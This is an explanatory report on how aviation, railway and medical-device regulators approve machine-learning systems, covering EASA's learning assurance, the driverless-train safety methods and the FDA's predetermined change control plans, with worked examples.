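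**Implementation.** Engineers may have to shrink the network to fit the aircraft's smaller processor, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. They must then show that the converted network still meets its requirements. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA draws this whole process as a W, whose extra strokes represent the data and training. Engineers verify these before putting the network into the aircraft's computer, then verify the network again.

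Engineers can also return to conventional assurance at this stage, because the onboard program that does the network's multiplication and addition is ordinary software that they can trace to requirements. They can show that the program executes the network correctly, but not that the network's outputs are right.

**Integration.** Finally, the manufacturer connects the network to the camera, the path calculation and the display, and tests the complete system in flight. Other parts can now make up for some of the network's weaknesses. One frame with misplaced corners does little harm if the software compares it with earlier frames. An independent safety monitor could compare the detected runway with the aircraft's satellite position and an airport database, and blank the display if they don't match. This check would catch the network mistaking the parallel taxiway for the runway, and it wouldn't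 depend on how the network works.

EASA calls this last line of defence AI safety risk mitigation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists it as one of the four building blocks of EASA's approach, alongside a trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance and human factors. By including it, EASA sensibly acknowledges that learning assurance and explanations may leave some risk that only the surrounding system can control.

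### Explanations and monitoring in service

Engineers, accident investigators and pilots need different explanations of a network's output. In Issue 02, EASA places explainability for developers and investigators under AI assurance, and explainability for the people using the system under human factors. An engineer might want a map of which parts of a picture most influenced the result, to check that the network responds to the runway and not to the hangar beside it. An investigator needs a recording of the camera's images and the network's outputs. A pilot 20 seconds from touchdown needs to know only whether the outline on the display is reliable enough to follow.

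EASA asks only that the level of explanation suit the safety and operational context, which is far less than a full account of why the network produced a particular output. Methods that highlight parts of an image give only an approximate account. An explanation may also make a wrong answer more persuasive. For example, if the network mistook a taxiway for the runway, a neat outline around the taxiway would look just as convincing as a correct one.

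The manufacturer's work continues after approval. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article for the aviation training industry, EASA said that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. For the runway camera, a useful indicator might be the average difference, across landings at each airport, between the runway position it detects and the position calculated from satellite data. A gradual rise at one airport would suggest that something there had changed.

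EASA's proposal excludes learning in operation from safety-related systems, so an aircraft is not allowed to correct a weakness in its own neural network. The manufacturer must retrain the network on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. Until then, a network with a known weakness can remain in service.

### How much evidence is enough

Issue 02 scales its objectives to the risk, so a minor function may have to meet fewer of them, or meet them less rigorously. Halldale reports that EASA also intends to cap the criticality of AI systems at first. Under such a cap, a display that supplements what pilots can already see has a fairly clear route to approval, but a camera that alone guided an airliner to the ground in fog would probably have none for now, because its failure could be catastrophic.

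Similar reasoning applies to the software tools that engineers use during development. Suppose the manufacturer uses another AI model to label its training pictures. According to EASA, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the manufacturer relies on the labels without such a check, it should qualify the labelling tool to a level that matches the risk. Checking a million labels by hand is expensive, so the choice between checking the labels and qualifying the tool greatly affects a project's cost.

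The trustworthiness analysis also includes an assessment of ethics. Many of its questions, such as those about personal data and unfair bias, hardly apply to a camera that photographs runways, but the risk of de-skilling does. Pilots who use the display on every approach may become worse at judging an approach without it, and they will need that skill when the monitor blanks the screen. De-skilling is among the topics in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which Waller presented to aviation officials in Southeast Asia in November 2025.

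### From concept paper to regulation

EASA has developed its guidance a few techniques at a time. A first concept paper in December 2021 covered level 1, and Issue 02 extended the guidance to level 2.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning at levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning | Proposal; consultation closed 10 March 2026 |
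| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 | Draft guidance; comments closed 12 August 2026 |

Guidance of this kind can still bind a particular applicant. When an aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover, the regulator can set special conditions for that project. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already using its first two concept papers this way. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approvals might be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

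NPA 2025-07 would turn the guidance into a common set of detailed specifications for all of aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data. The framework will later extend to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based and hybrid systems and generative AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal therefore covers the runway camera but not a cockpit assistant based on a large language model.

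The specifications can have little effect until the aviation regulations refer to them, which none currently does. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists the regulations that the agency intends to amend, including those on airworthiness, air operations, air traffic control and aerodromes, and the drone regulation on which SORA is based.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled a second proposal for the first quarter of 2026, to begin this work in the areas of aviation named in the AI Act, and another for the fourth quarter, on other areas such as aerodromes. But in late July, EASA's list of consultations still showed only NPA 2025-07 under this project. EASA's September paper for Asia-Pacific authorities did not mention a second proposal among the agency's recent work either. That month the agency was still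 "moving toward domain-specific requirements", according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

Binding rules will take longer still, because EASA must send its opinion to the European Commission, which adopts the regulations. According to the safety plan, EASA consulted on rules for electric and hybrid aircraft in December 2021, and the Commission adopted them in January 2025. If the AI rules take as long, a proposal in early 2027 would become law around 2030.

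Proposed Issue 03 covers harder cases. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. There may be no labelled pictures to inspect, so engineers must examine the simulator and the reward instead. For example, a camera system trained to land smoothly might learn to float too far down the runway if the reward omitted distance. At level 3, according to EASA (2026), the person responsible may be far away or absent during the operation, so the system would have to manage without the pilot who looks out of the window in the level 1 example.

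Symbolic AI, the other addition, works from explicit rules and stored knowledge. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards have led some applicants to return to such methods. Rules that people can read are easier to trace to requirements than a trained network is, but nobody has written a good set of rules for recognising a runway in a photograph, so a practical system may well combine rules with a trained network.

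### The American approach and a shared standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates learned AI, which stays the same after approval, from learning AI, which can change. EASA's levels are based instead on who makes the decision. Under the FAA's distinction, the runway camera is learned AI whether it advises a pilot or lands the aircraft alone.

Neither agency is ready to approve safety-related systems that keep learning in operation, and both want to gain experience with less critical uses first. The American roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, partly because such language obscures the responsibility of the people who design and use it. EASA's term "human-AI teaming" does not fit easily with that advice, although its framework still requires a defined human role and human oversight at level 2.

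They differ more in how far they have worked out the details. The FAA's roadmap sets out principles and a programme of work, while EASA's concept papers list objectives that an applicant can start to satisfy. A manufacturer that wants to sell the runway camera in both the United States and Europe would like to prepare its evidence only once. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, set up a joint working group on machine learning for this purpose. The group had not finished its standard when EASA published Issue 02, but EASA planned to draw on it for the means of compliance.

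The agencies also work together directly. The group that helped draft NPA 2025-07 included the FAA as well as Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the simulator company CAE, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The FAA's involvement makes European and American rules less likely to contradict each other. The companies' involvement gives them a say in the requirements for products they may later submit for approval, as happened with SORA.

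### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, made the sharpest public criticisms. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that rules should not grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This is an objection to level 2, where the system decides and acts under supervision. EASA holds that it can match the safeguards to the system's authority and potential for harm. The pilots' concern about supervision is reasonable, because supervision can fail in ways that a classification does not reveal. But ordinary autopilots have long acted on their own under a pilot's supervision, so a ban on delegating any authority to AI would treat a component more strictly than existing automation because it was trained.

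The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Engineers can record a neural network's inputs, outputs and every calculation in between, but they cannot turn those calculations into reasons that a pilot would recognise. Read strictly, the objection would exclude most of the systems that EASA's framework exists to approve. EASA instead combines explanations, tests, monitoring and limits on criticality. Its case is weakest where the network supplies information that nothing else on board can provide, because no other part of the aircraft can then check the result, as one can with the airport database.

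The pilots also worry that a system may stop answering at the edge of its operational design domain, or invent an answer without warning the crew. EASA names behaviour outside that domain as a specific problem for its rules to address. The pilots want a say over the data from their flights, which manufacturers would need for monitoring and retraining. They ask for collective consent, protection against punitive or commercial use, and compensation when companies profit from the data. EASA's data requirements deal mainly with quality, traceability and bias, so they do not settle who should benefit. How the data is used also affects safety, because pilots who fear that recordings will be used against them have less reason to cooperate with the monitoring.

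Approval of the more ambitious systems may be far off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at level 3B until 2050. He advises training schools to concentrate on level 1 for now.

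## How have railways approved trains without drivers, and what changes on open track?

Railways were running driverless trains without learned components decades before EASA began drafting rules for such components. Metro builders closed off the track so that very little could get in front of a train, and left the driving to signalling that follows written rules. An open line has level crossings, trespassers and fallen trees, so something must watch the track ahead in the driver's place. Developers mostly propose cameras and other sensors with trained software, which is difficult to approve under the railways' usual procedure.

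### The grades of automation

An international standard for urban railways, IEC 62290, defines five grades of automation, and main-line engineers have borrowed the scale.

| Grade | Who or what drives | Who watches the track | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by sight | The driver | Street trams |
| 1 | A driver, with equipment that brakes the train if it goes too fast or too far | The driver | Many main-line trains |
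| 2 | A computer between stations, with a driver in the cab | The driver | London's Victoria line |
| 3 | A computer, with an attendant elsewhere on the train | Nobody, as a rule | Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | A computer, with no staff aboard | Nobody | Copenhagen Metro |

For a safety regulator, the largest step is from grade 2 to grade 3, because nobody remains in the cab to notice a person on the line, though a driver who has watched a computer drive for hours may not notice either. Like EASA's levels of authority, the grades do not depend on how engineers made the software, so a grade 4 metro may use no machine learning.

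### How metros managed without a driver

On a driverless metro, the signalling system tracks every train and calculates how far each can go before reaching the train ahead, a set of unlocked points or the end of the line. An onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can stop within that distance, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so a train travelling at 80 kilometres per hour that slows by one metre per second every second needs about 250 metres to stop.

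This calculation uses only positions, speeds and the states of equipment. Engineers can list the possible values, trace each rule to a requirement and examine what happens when a part fails, much as they do for an aircraft's altitude hold. If the computer no longer has one of these values, it stops the train.

The signalling does not detect a suitcase or a child on the rails, so metro builders kept them off with tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors. Vancouver and Nuremberg left their platforms open and installed sensors that stop trains when something enters the track area. These sensors don't need to distinguish a child from a suitcase, because the train should stop for either.

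### When a change counts as significant

On main lines, a company that wants to remove the driver must follow the Common Safety Method, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). The method is binding in the European Union and in Great Britain, where ORR can exclude metros from it. The railways with the most experience of driverless trains may therefore fall outside the method, although their operators can follow it voluntarily.

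The company first asks whether the change affects safety, and if so, whether it is significant. It considers six things:

- how bad the worst credible failure would be;
- how new the change is to the industry or the company;
- how complex it is;
- whether the company could monitor it and intervene;
- whether the company could reverse it;
- what it amounts to when combined with other recent changes.

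The method sets no thresholds or order of priority, so the company relies on expert judgement and records its reasons. The independent assessor cannot question the decision, though ORR may check how the company reached it.

Removing the driver from an open line would be a significant change on almost any reading, but adding a camera that only alerts the driver might not be. If the company later connected that camera to the brakes, and then removed the driver, it would have to consider the steps together, because the method forbids splitting a significant change into small ones. A change that is not significant still needs a risk assessment under ordinary safety law, but it does not need an independent assessor.

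### Three ways to accept a risk

For a significant change, the company defines the system, lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. For each hazard, it can choose among three ways of showing this.

A company can follow a code of practice, such as a European standard, if the railway industry widely recognises it and it covers the hazard. The risk then counts as acceptable without further analysis. The company can also compare the new system with a reference system, which is an existing system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The two must have similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environmental conditions. If neither approach covers the hazard, the company must explicitly estimate how often harm would occur and how severe it would be.

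The regulation gives numerical targets for failures of electronic functions. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills several people, the company need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is once in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running such a function for 20 hours a day, could have one failure about every 137 years under the stricter target and about every 16 months under the looser one.

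These targets apply to individual functions, not to a whole railway. Besides meeting them, the company must follow processes from commonly acknowledged standards to control systematic failures, which recur under particular combinations of inputs or conditions.

The independent assessor examines the process and its results. The assessor can be a department of the same company if it has separate line management, had no part in developing the safety measures and is free of undue commercial influence. The company may reject the assessor's conclusions if it records why, and the company itself declares that it has controlled the hazards. When a new train also needs ORR's authorisation, ORR accepts that declaration unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

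This makes the regulator less directly involved in checking the design than EASA is when it verifies a higher-risk drone. ORR does not intend to act as an assessor, so a driverless train on an open line would depend heavily on whether the assessor understood machine learning well enough to challenge the developer. The accreditation criteria require competence in the part of the railway being changed, but do not mention machine learning.

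### Looking for obstacles on an open line

In October 2021, Deutsche Bahn and Siemens demonstrated automated trains on part of the Hamburg S-Bahn, an ordinary suburban railway, with drivers still in the cab. A related trial, Sensors4Rail, fitted a Hamburg train with cameras, radar and laser scanners to detect its surroundings. To move to grade 4, with a neural network watching the track instead of a driver, the operator would have to show that the risk of hitting an obstacle was acceptable.

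A company would have trouble finding a code of practice for driverless trains. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a design study for driverless freight trains, approved standards for certifying safety-critical autonomous trains were still unavailable. ORR's guidance lets companies borrow a code from another sector, such as aviation, if they can justify it to the assessor. EASA's learning assurance is a possible candidate, but the part that covers systems without human oversight is still only draft guidance. The company would also have to show that a method developed for aircraft can control railway hazards, such as a cyclist on a level crossing.

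A reference system is no easier to find. Driverless metros have similar signalling, but they run on closed track and have no comparable lookout function. Rio Tinto's iron-ore trains have run without drivers across open desert in Western Australia since 2018, but a private freight line in a nearly empty region has little in common with a railway through Hamburg.

The operator might propose the existing train with its human driver as the reference. Accident records show which obstacles trains hit, but contain much less about those that drivers noticed in time or missed without consequence, so the level of safety to match is uncertain. ORR also warns that service history alone is unlikely to prove a high-integrity technical system safe. It expects the new system to adopt the old one's engineering principles, including its redundancy, but a driver's eyesight has no engineering design to copy.

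The remaining option is to estimate the risk explicitly. Suppose an obstacle lies in a train's path once in 10,000 operating hours, and hitting it would kill one or two people. If the assessor agreed to count only missed obstacles as failures, the system could miss one in 1,000 and still meet the target of one failure in ten million hours. If the collision could derail a full passenger train, the target would be stricter, and the system could miss only one in 100,000. A line with more trespassers or fewer fences would need a better detector.

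Speed makes detection harder. A train travelling at 160 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs 1.4 kilometres to stop. At that distance, an adult is only about nine pixels tall in an image 4,000 pixels wide that covers 30 degrees. Drivers often cannot stop in time either, which is a reason not to demand perfection from the machine. The design study deals with slow freight trains, which are an easier place to start.

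The study treats the neural networks that detect obstacles separately from the rest of the system. Engineers can use conventional methods to design and certify the train's reaction to a reported obstacle and its switch to a restricted mode when a sensor fails. For detection, the study combines redundant channels with a statistical method for testing the networks. It finds that the resulting hazard rate can be acceptable in some settings if its assumptions hold.

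The most important assumption is that the channels fail independently. Suppose each of three channels misses one obstacle in 100, and the train brakes when any of them detects an obstacle. If the channels are independent, the system would miss one obstacle in a million. But if low sun or wet snow causes all three to miss the same obstacle in one case out of 1,000, the system would miss roughly a thousand times as many. The Common Safety Method requires estimates that do not change greatly when an input changes slightly, so the company would need strong evidence of independence.

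Many of a neural network's errors are also systematic failures. A network that misses a person lying across the rails will probably miss another in the same light. A good average error rate therefore does not satisfy the method unless the company also follows a recognised process for preventing such errors. The main railway software standard offers very little help with this.

### What the software standard allows

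EN 50716 is the European standard for railway software. CENELEC, Europe's electrotechnical standards body, published it in 2023. Its five assurance levels are Basic Integrity, for the least critical software, and safety integrity levels 1 to 4. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" for software architecture at levels 1 to 4, and makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity.

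A developer may still use a technique that the standard recommends against if the quality plan explains why, and the assessor may accept the result. But it is much easier to use only the combinations of techniques that the standard approves, because the assessor must accept those and check only that the developer applied them correctly. A company with a trained obstacle detector would have to argue against the standard's recommendation while relying on the same standard for the rest of its software.

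The position has hardly changed from the previous standard, EN 50128. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), EN 50128 recognised AI as useful for predicting faults, correcting defects and supporting maintenance, but only at the standard's lowest level. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) adds that the standard did not really address machine learning. National standards bodies have been replacing EN 50128 with EN 50716. In Slovakia, *Railway Applications* (2024), a notice from the national standards office, ÚNMS SR, set 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing the older standard.

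In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to its *Railway Applications* to clear up misunderstandings about AI. The draft adds guidance but no new technical requirements. Comments closed on 26 June, and publication is listed for April 2027. The draft names four problems that may not be solvable with techniques that exist or are in development. Three are familiar from aviation: incomplete training data, tests whose coverage nobody can measure, and doubt about whether the software learned the intended function. The fourth is that adversarial attacks may mislead the software, and the patterns it learned may not reflect real causes.

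EASA has drafted a process for managing such problems in less critical uses, but the railway committee argues that standards for AI in safety-critical work are still too immature to justify relaxing its recommendation. This caution avoids giving developers a checklist that might not work. It also leaves each developer and assessor to work out an acceptable argument alone, and assessors may well accept different arguments.

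The draft is more permissive about tools. It would clarify that the "not recommended" entry applies to software running on the railway, not directly to the tools engineers use to develop it. For example, an engineer could use a language model to draft test cases from written requirements. If the tool runs in the cloud and its model keeps changing, the draft advises recording the version and considering a local copy, so that others can reproduce the work.

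### Britain's decision to adapt existing law

The *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) applies existing law to AI and proposes no AI-specific rules. The plan has no legal force of its own. ORR published it in May 2026 after three government ministers asked how the regulator would support safe innovation and economic growth. ORR sees its role as regulating what railways do with AI, not AI itself.

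The plan contains six actions. Two concern how duties apply: a Digital Safety Strategy with an accompanying chapter on risk, and the amended guidance that ORR has promised by the end of 2026. ORR also intends to report by the end of March 2027 on how AI is used in authorising trains and infrastructure, including by applicants who use it to generate evidence, and on whether supervised trials called sandboxes would help. The other actions concern ORR's own data analysis and access to data.

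The Office of Rail and Road's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail* (2026), a press release, promised the Digital Safety Strategy by the end of September 2026. It is unclear whether ORR met that date. According to the plan, the strategy will set out how ORR expects companies to manage digital risks, including those from AI, within their safety management systems, in the same way as traditional risks. It will also call for closer cooperation between manufacturers and the companies that run the railway, since an operator would struggle to assess a neural network if the supplier did not explain how it was trained. The Office of Rail and Road (2025) estimated the consultancy contract to develop the strategy and the risk chapter at only £25,000 before tax.

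Adapting existing law makes sense for much of what railways want to do with AI. A review of the safety regulations found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance, and clearer guidance can help with that. The plan's trial projects cover maintaining infrastructure, generating timetables and running the network, where people can often check the output before it affects a train.

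Guidance will help less with a driverless train on an open line. ORR can explain how the Common Safety Method already applies to such a train, but the developer has no recognised technical method for showing that a trained detector is reliable enough, and guidance on the law will not provide one. Sandboxes could help more if they produced evidence that other companies could use.

### The record of driverless metros

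Kobe opened a driverless line in 1981 and Lille followed in 1983. By 2018, more than 40 cities had fully automated metro lines, with about 1,000 kilometres of route in total. Serious accidents have been rare, but they have happened:

| Place | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 1993 | A train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people |
| Yokohama | 2019 | A train set off backwards from a terminus because of a broken wire, injuring more than a dozen people |
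| Kuala Lumpur | 2021 | An empty train under manual control collided with an automatic one, injuring more than 200 people |
| Shanghai | 2022 | A passenger died after becoming trapped between a train and a platform door |

The record is good evidence that rule-based signalling on closed track can replace a driver, but weaknesses remain. In Yokohama, the control system treated a train's change of direction as complete although the direction command had not reached the motors. In Kuala Lumpur, the danger arose when a person took over a train that normally drove itself.

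The record is weaker evidence that automation itself makes metros safer. Most driverless lines are fairly new, with modern equipment and often platform doors, so comparing them with older lines doesn't separate the effect of automation from the effects of these other features. Paris offers a fairer comparison because it converted Line 1, which opened in 1900, to driverless running in 2011 and 2012. But the same project added platform doors, which prevent people from falling onto the track whether or not trains have drivers.

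The metros' experience provides almost no evidence about how well trains can recognise obstacles on open track. None of the four accidents involved a car, a fallen tree or a trespasser in the train's path, because the builders had kept such things out, so another billion hours on closed track would add little. Railways could gather more relevant evidence by running detectors on open lines while drivers remain in charge, and recording every case where the driver and the detector disagree. They would learn about an obstacle that both had missed only if the train hit it or someone reported it later.

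## How do medical device regulators let an AI product change after approval?

The FDA lets the maker of an AI device apply for approval of future changes together with the device. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes and the tests that each one must pass. It can then release a retrained model without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Regulators elsewhere have endorsed the idea, but few have given it as firm a legal basis.

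### Why the usual rule suits retraining badly

Devices that need the FDA's permission reach the American market by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the maker argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The riskiest devices, such as implanted heart valves, need premarket approval, for which the maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective. Of the 168 moderate-risk machine-learning devices that the FDA cleared in 2024, 94.6% took the 510(k) route, according to *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*.

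After a device receives 510(k) clearance, its maker must file a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The rule is broader for devices with premarket approval, which normally need a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

Requiring a new filing for each significant change works well enough for a catheter, whose maker may change the plastic once in ten years. But retraining can alter every weight in an AI model, so it could significantly affect the results even if average accuracy rises. The maker must then either file repeatedly or leave known weaknesses in place while it collects improvements for a single filing. When Healthcare Dive reported on the FDA's guidance in December 2024, none of the AI devices on the market learned while in use.

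The FDA first proposed change plans in 2019, and the 2022 statute gave them a legal basis. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued on 4 December 2024, gives the details. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025), and kept the same three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. Separate guidance on change plans for all devices was still a draft in May 2026.

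### What goes into a plan

The first part describes the changes, which the FDA recommends limiting to a small number of specific ones that the maker can verify and validate. A maker might retrain the model on more data of the same type to improve its accuracy, make it work with another manufacturer's scanner, or improve it for a group of patients already in the approved population for whom there was too little data.

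The second part is the protocol for making and testing the changes. For each change, the maker explains how it will collect and label data, what will trigger retraining, which parts of the model may change, how it will measure the result and how it will install the update. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original and the most recent version. Without the comparison with the original, a model allowed to lose two percentage points per update could lose ten points over five updates and still pass each time.

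In the third part, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination. Two changes that are harmless alone may cause harm together. For example, retraining might improve accuracy on the old scanners but reduce it on a newly added one.

The plan must also state whether people or software will install the changes. The FDA is willing to consider plans for learning in operation, which EASA's proposal excludes from safety-related systems. The FDA suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software may change by itself, and asks them to discuss such plans with the agency first. A plan may allow different changes at different hospitals. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition, and installs the new model only at the relevant sites. Two hospitals could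 then own the same product but run different models, and a performance figure from one would be weak evidence of performance at the other.

### A chest X-ray model, retrained twice

Another of the FDA's examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA leaves the thresholds blank, so the numbers here are invented.

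The original model flags 88% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of well-placed tubes unflagged (its specificity). The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to raise sensitivity above 90%, provided specificity does not fall below 88%. To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each measure must clear its threshold. The maker sets aside 1,000 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with well-placed ones for testing, and gives the developers no access to them.

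| | Original | Threshold in the plan | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88% | Above 90% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| Lower confidence limit | | | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 90% | Above 88% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Lower confidence limit | | | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| Outcome | | | Release | Do not release |

The maker can release the first retrained model, update the labelling and file the evidence in its own quality system. The second model is better at finding misplaced tubes, and its measured specificity is above the threshold, but the test cannot rule out a true value below 88%. The maker must therefore record the failure and keep this model off the market.

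If 2% of tubes are misplaced, the second model would find about three more misplaced tubes than the first in 10,000 X-rays, but it would also raise about 200 more false flags. Radiologists who see too many false flags may start to ignore them. The maker and the FDA agreed on how many false flags were acceptable before anyone saw the results, so the maker cannot now change that limit to fit its new model.

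The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that something unrelated to the plan caused the failure, such as a file transfer that corrupted some of the images. To accept more false flags, it has to apply to change the plan.

Repeated testing can also let a poor model through. If a maker tests 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% and each on fresh images, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will clear the sensitivity threshold by luck. Reusing the same images adds another problem, because the developers gradually learn what is in them. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

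The maker of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, updated it in much the same way, under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

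### When the maker must apply again

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and the FDA will seldom accept one that changes the patients or conditions for which the device is indicated. The maker of the feeding-tube software would need a new submission to add detection of collapsed lungs, even if the new function were just as accurate.

It is sometimes less obvious whether the plan covers a change. In another FDA example, a maker retrains a patient monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and discovers that the new model can predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker must apply again before advertising this ability. Software that analyses skin lesions may move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification, but not to a thermal camera. The maker also may not offer it directly to patients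 if the FDA approved it for doctors, because use by patients introduces risks that nobody assessed.

Even a change on the list needs a new submission if the maker departs from the protocol. The FDA gives the example of a maker that had to use a different reference standard, the method that establishes the correct answer for each case. The new model might be good, but the maker did not run the test that the FDA approved. A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

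Changes to the plan generally also need a new submission. Under the statute, a competitor that claims equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after it has gone through a later submission. This rule keeps devices from diverging from their predicates through a series of small changes.

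### What users learn about a change

A doctor who has worked with a model for a year knows roughly when to doubt it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. The statute lets the FDA require labelling that users need as the device changes, and require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has a plan, and warn that updates may change its performance, inputs or use.

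After each update, users should be able to find out what changed, which data the maker used, how well the current version performs and how the maker installed the update. The labelling should leave out changes that the maker has planned but not made, since a hospital might otherwise rely on an ability its version lacks. The FDA also asks makers to consider whether users can decline an update and whether an earlier version can be restored, but it sets no fixed requirement on either point.

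### Europe, Britain and the shared principles

In the European Union, most AI devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker must tell the notified body about substantial changes, and the body decides whether to assess the device again. The EU AI Act separately requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the maker defined in advance and documented during the first assessment.

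This resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. The Act's concept of "substantial modification" also has no equivalent in the device regulation, so a retrained model might be exempt under one law and need assessment under the other. The AI Act is in force, but its requirements for AI in medical devices did not yet apply in December 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the device regulation itself, which would remove some of the uncertainty.

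Britain's device regulations date from 2002, long before makers retrained models in service. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has included change plans in its reform programme since 2022. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, a test scheme that does not itself grant approval. Makers try out products under supervision with the regulator, the health service and the bodies that certify devices, so that all of them can learn which evidence is hard to produce.

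The MHRA chose five products for the first round. One monitored other AI tools in hospitals for declining performance, which is directly relevant to deciding when a model needs retraining. Two used language models, one to answer doctors' questions from national clinical guidelines and the other to draft the summary of a radiology report. A second round with seven products followed in 2025. The scheme is better suited to finding regulatory problems than to measuring safety, because so few products take part.

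The American, Canadian and British regulators have also agreed on two sets of voluntary principles. The first, from 2021, has ten principles of good machine learning practice that apply to the whole life of a device. They include keeping training and test data independent, using data that represent the intended patients, testing in clinically relevant conditions, judging how the human and the AI perform as a team, and monitoring models after release. These principles overlap with much of EASA's learning assurance but are far less detailed. The second set, from 2023, has five principles for change plans, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*.

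The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, took up the same five principles in August 2026. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) asks that plans be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent and designed for the product's whole life. The document has no legal force, and IMDRF warns that some countries do not accept such plans at all. Others may refuse changes that differ between hospitals or patients. A company that sells worldwide could therefore have to freeze a model in one country while updating it in another. IMDRF also suggests that if preparing a plan would delay the launch, makers can submit it with the first change to the device.

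### Devices that advise and devices that decide

The feeding-tube software only reorders a queue, and a radiologist still reads every image. If the software misses a problem, the patient may wait longer for the diagnosis but should still get it. American law excludes some advisory software from the definition of a device if it lets a clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, but software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Both approaches rely on clinicians to catch mistakes, and clinicians may come to trust the software too much.

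In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or repeat the test in 12 months. If the software misses the disease, a patient who needs treatment may be falsely reassured and go a year without another test.

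The maker tested IDx-DR on 900 adults with diabetes but no known eye disease at ten American primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course, which made the test realistic. An independent reading centre established the correct answers using better photographs and three-dimensional scans of the retina. The maker had set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance.

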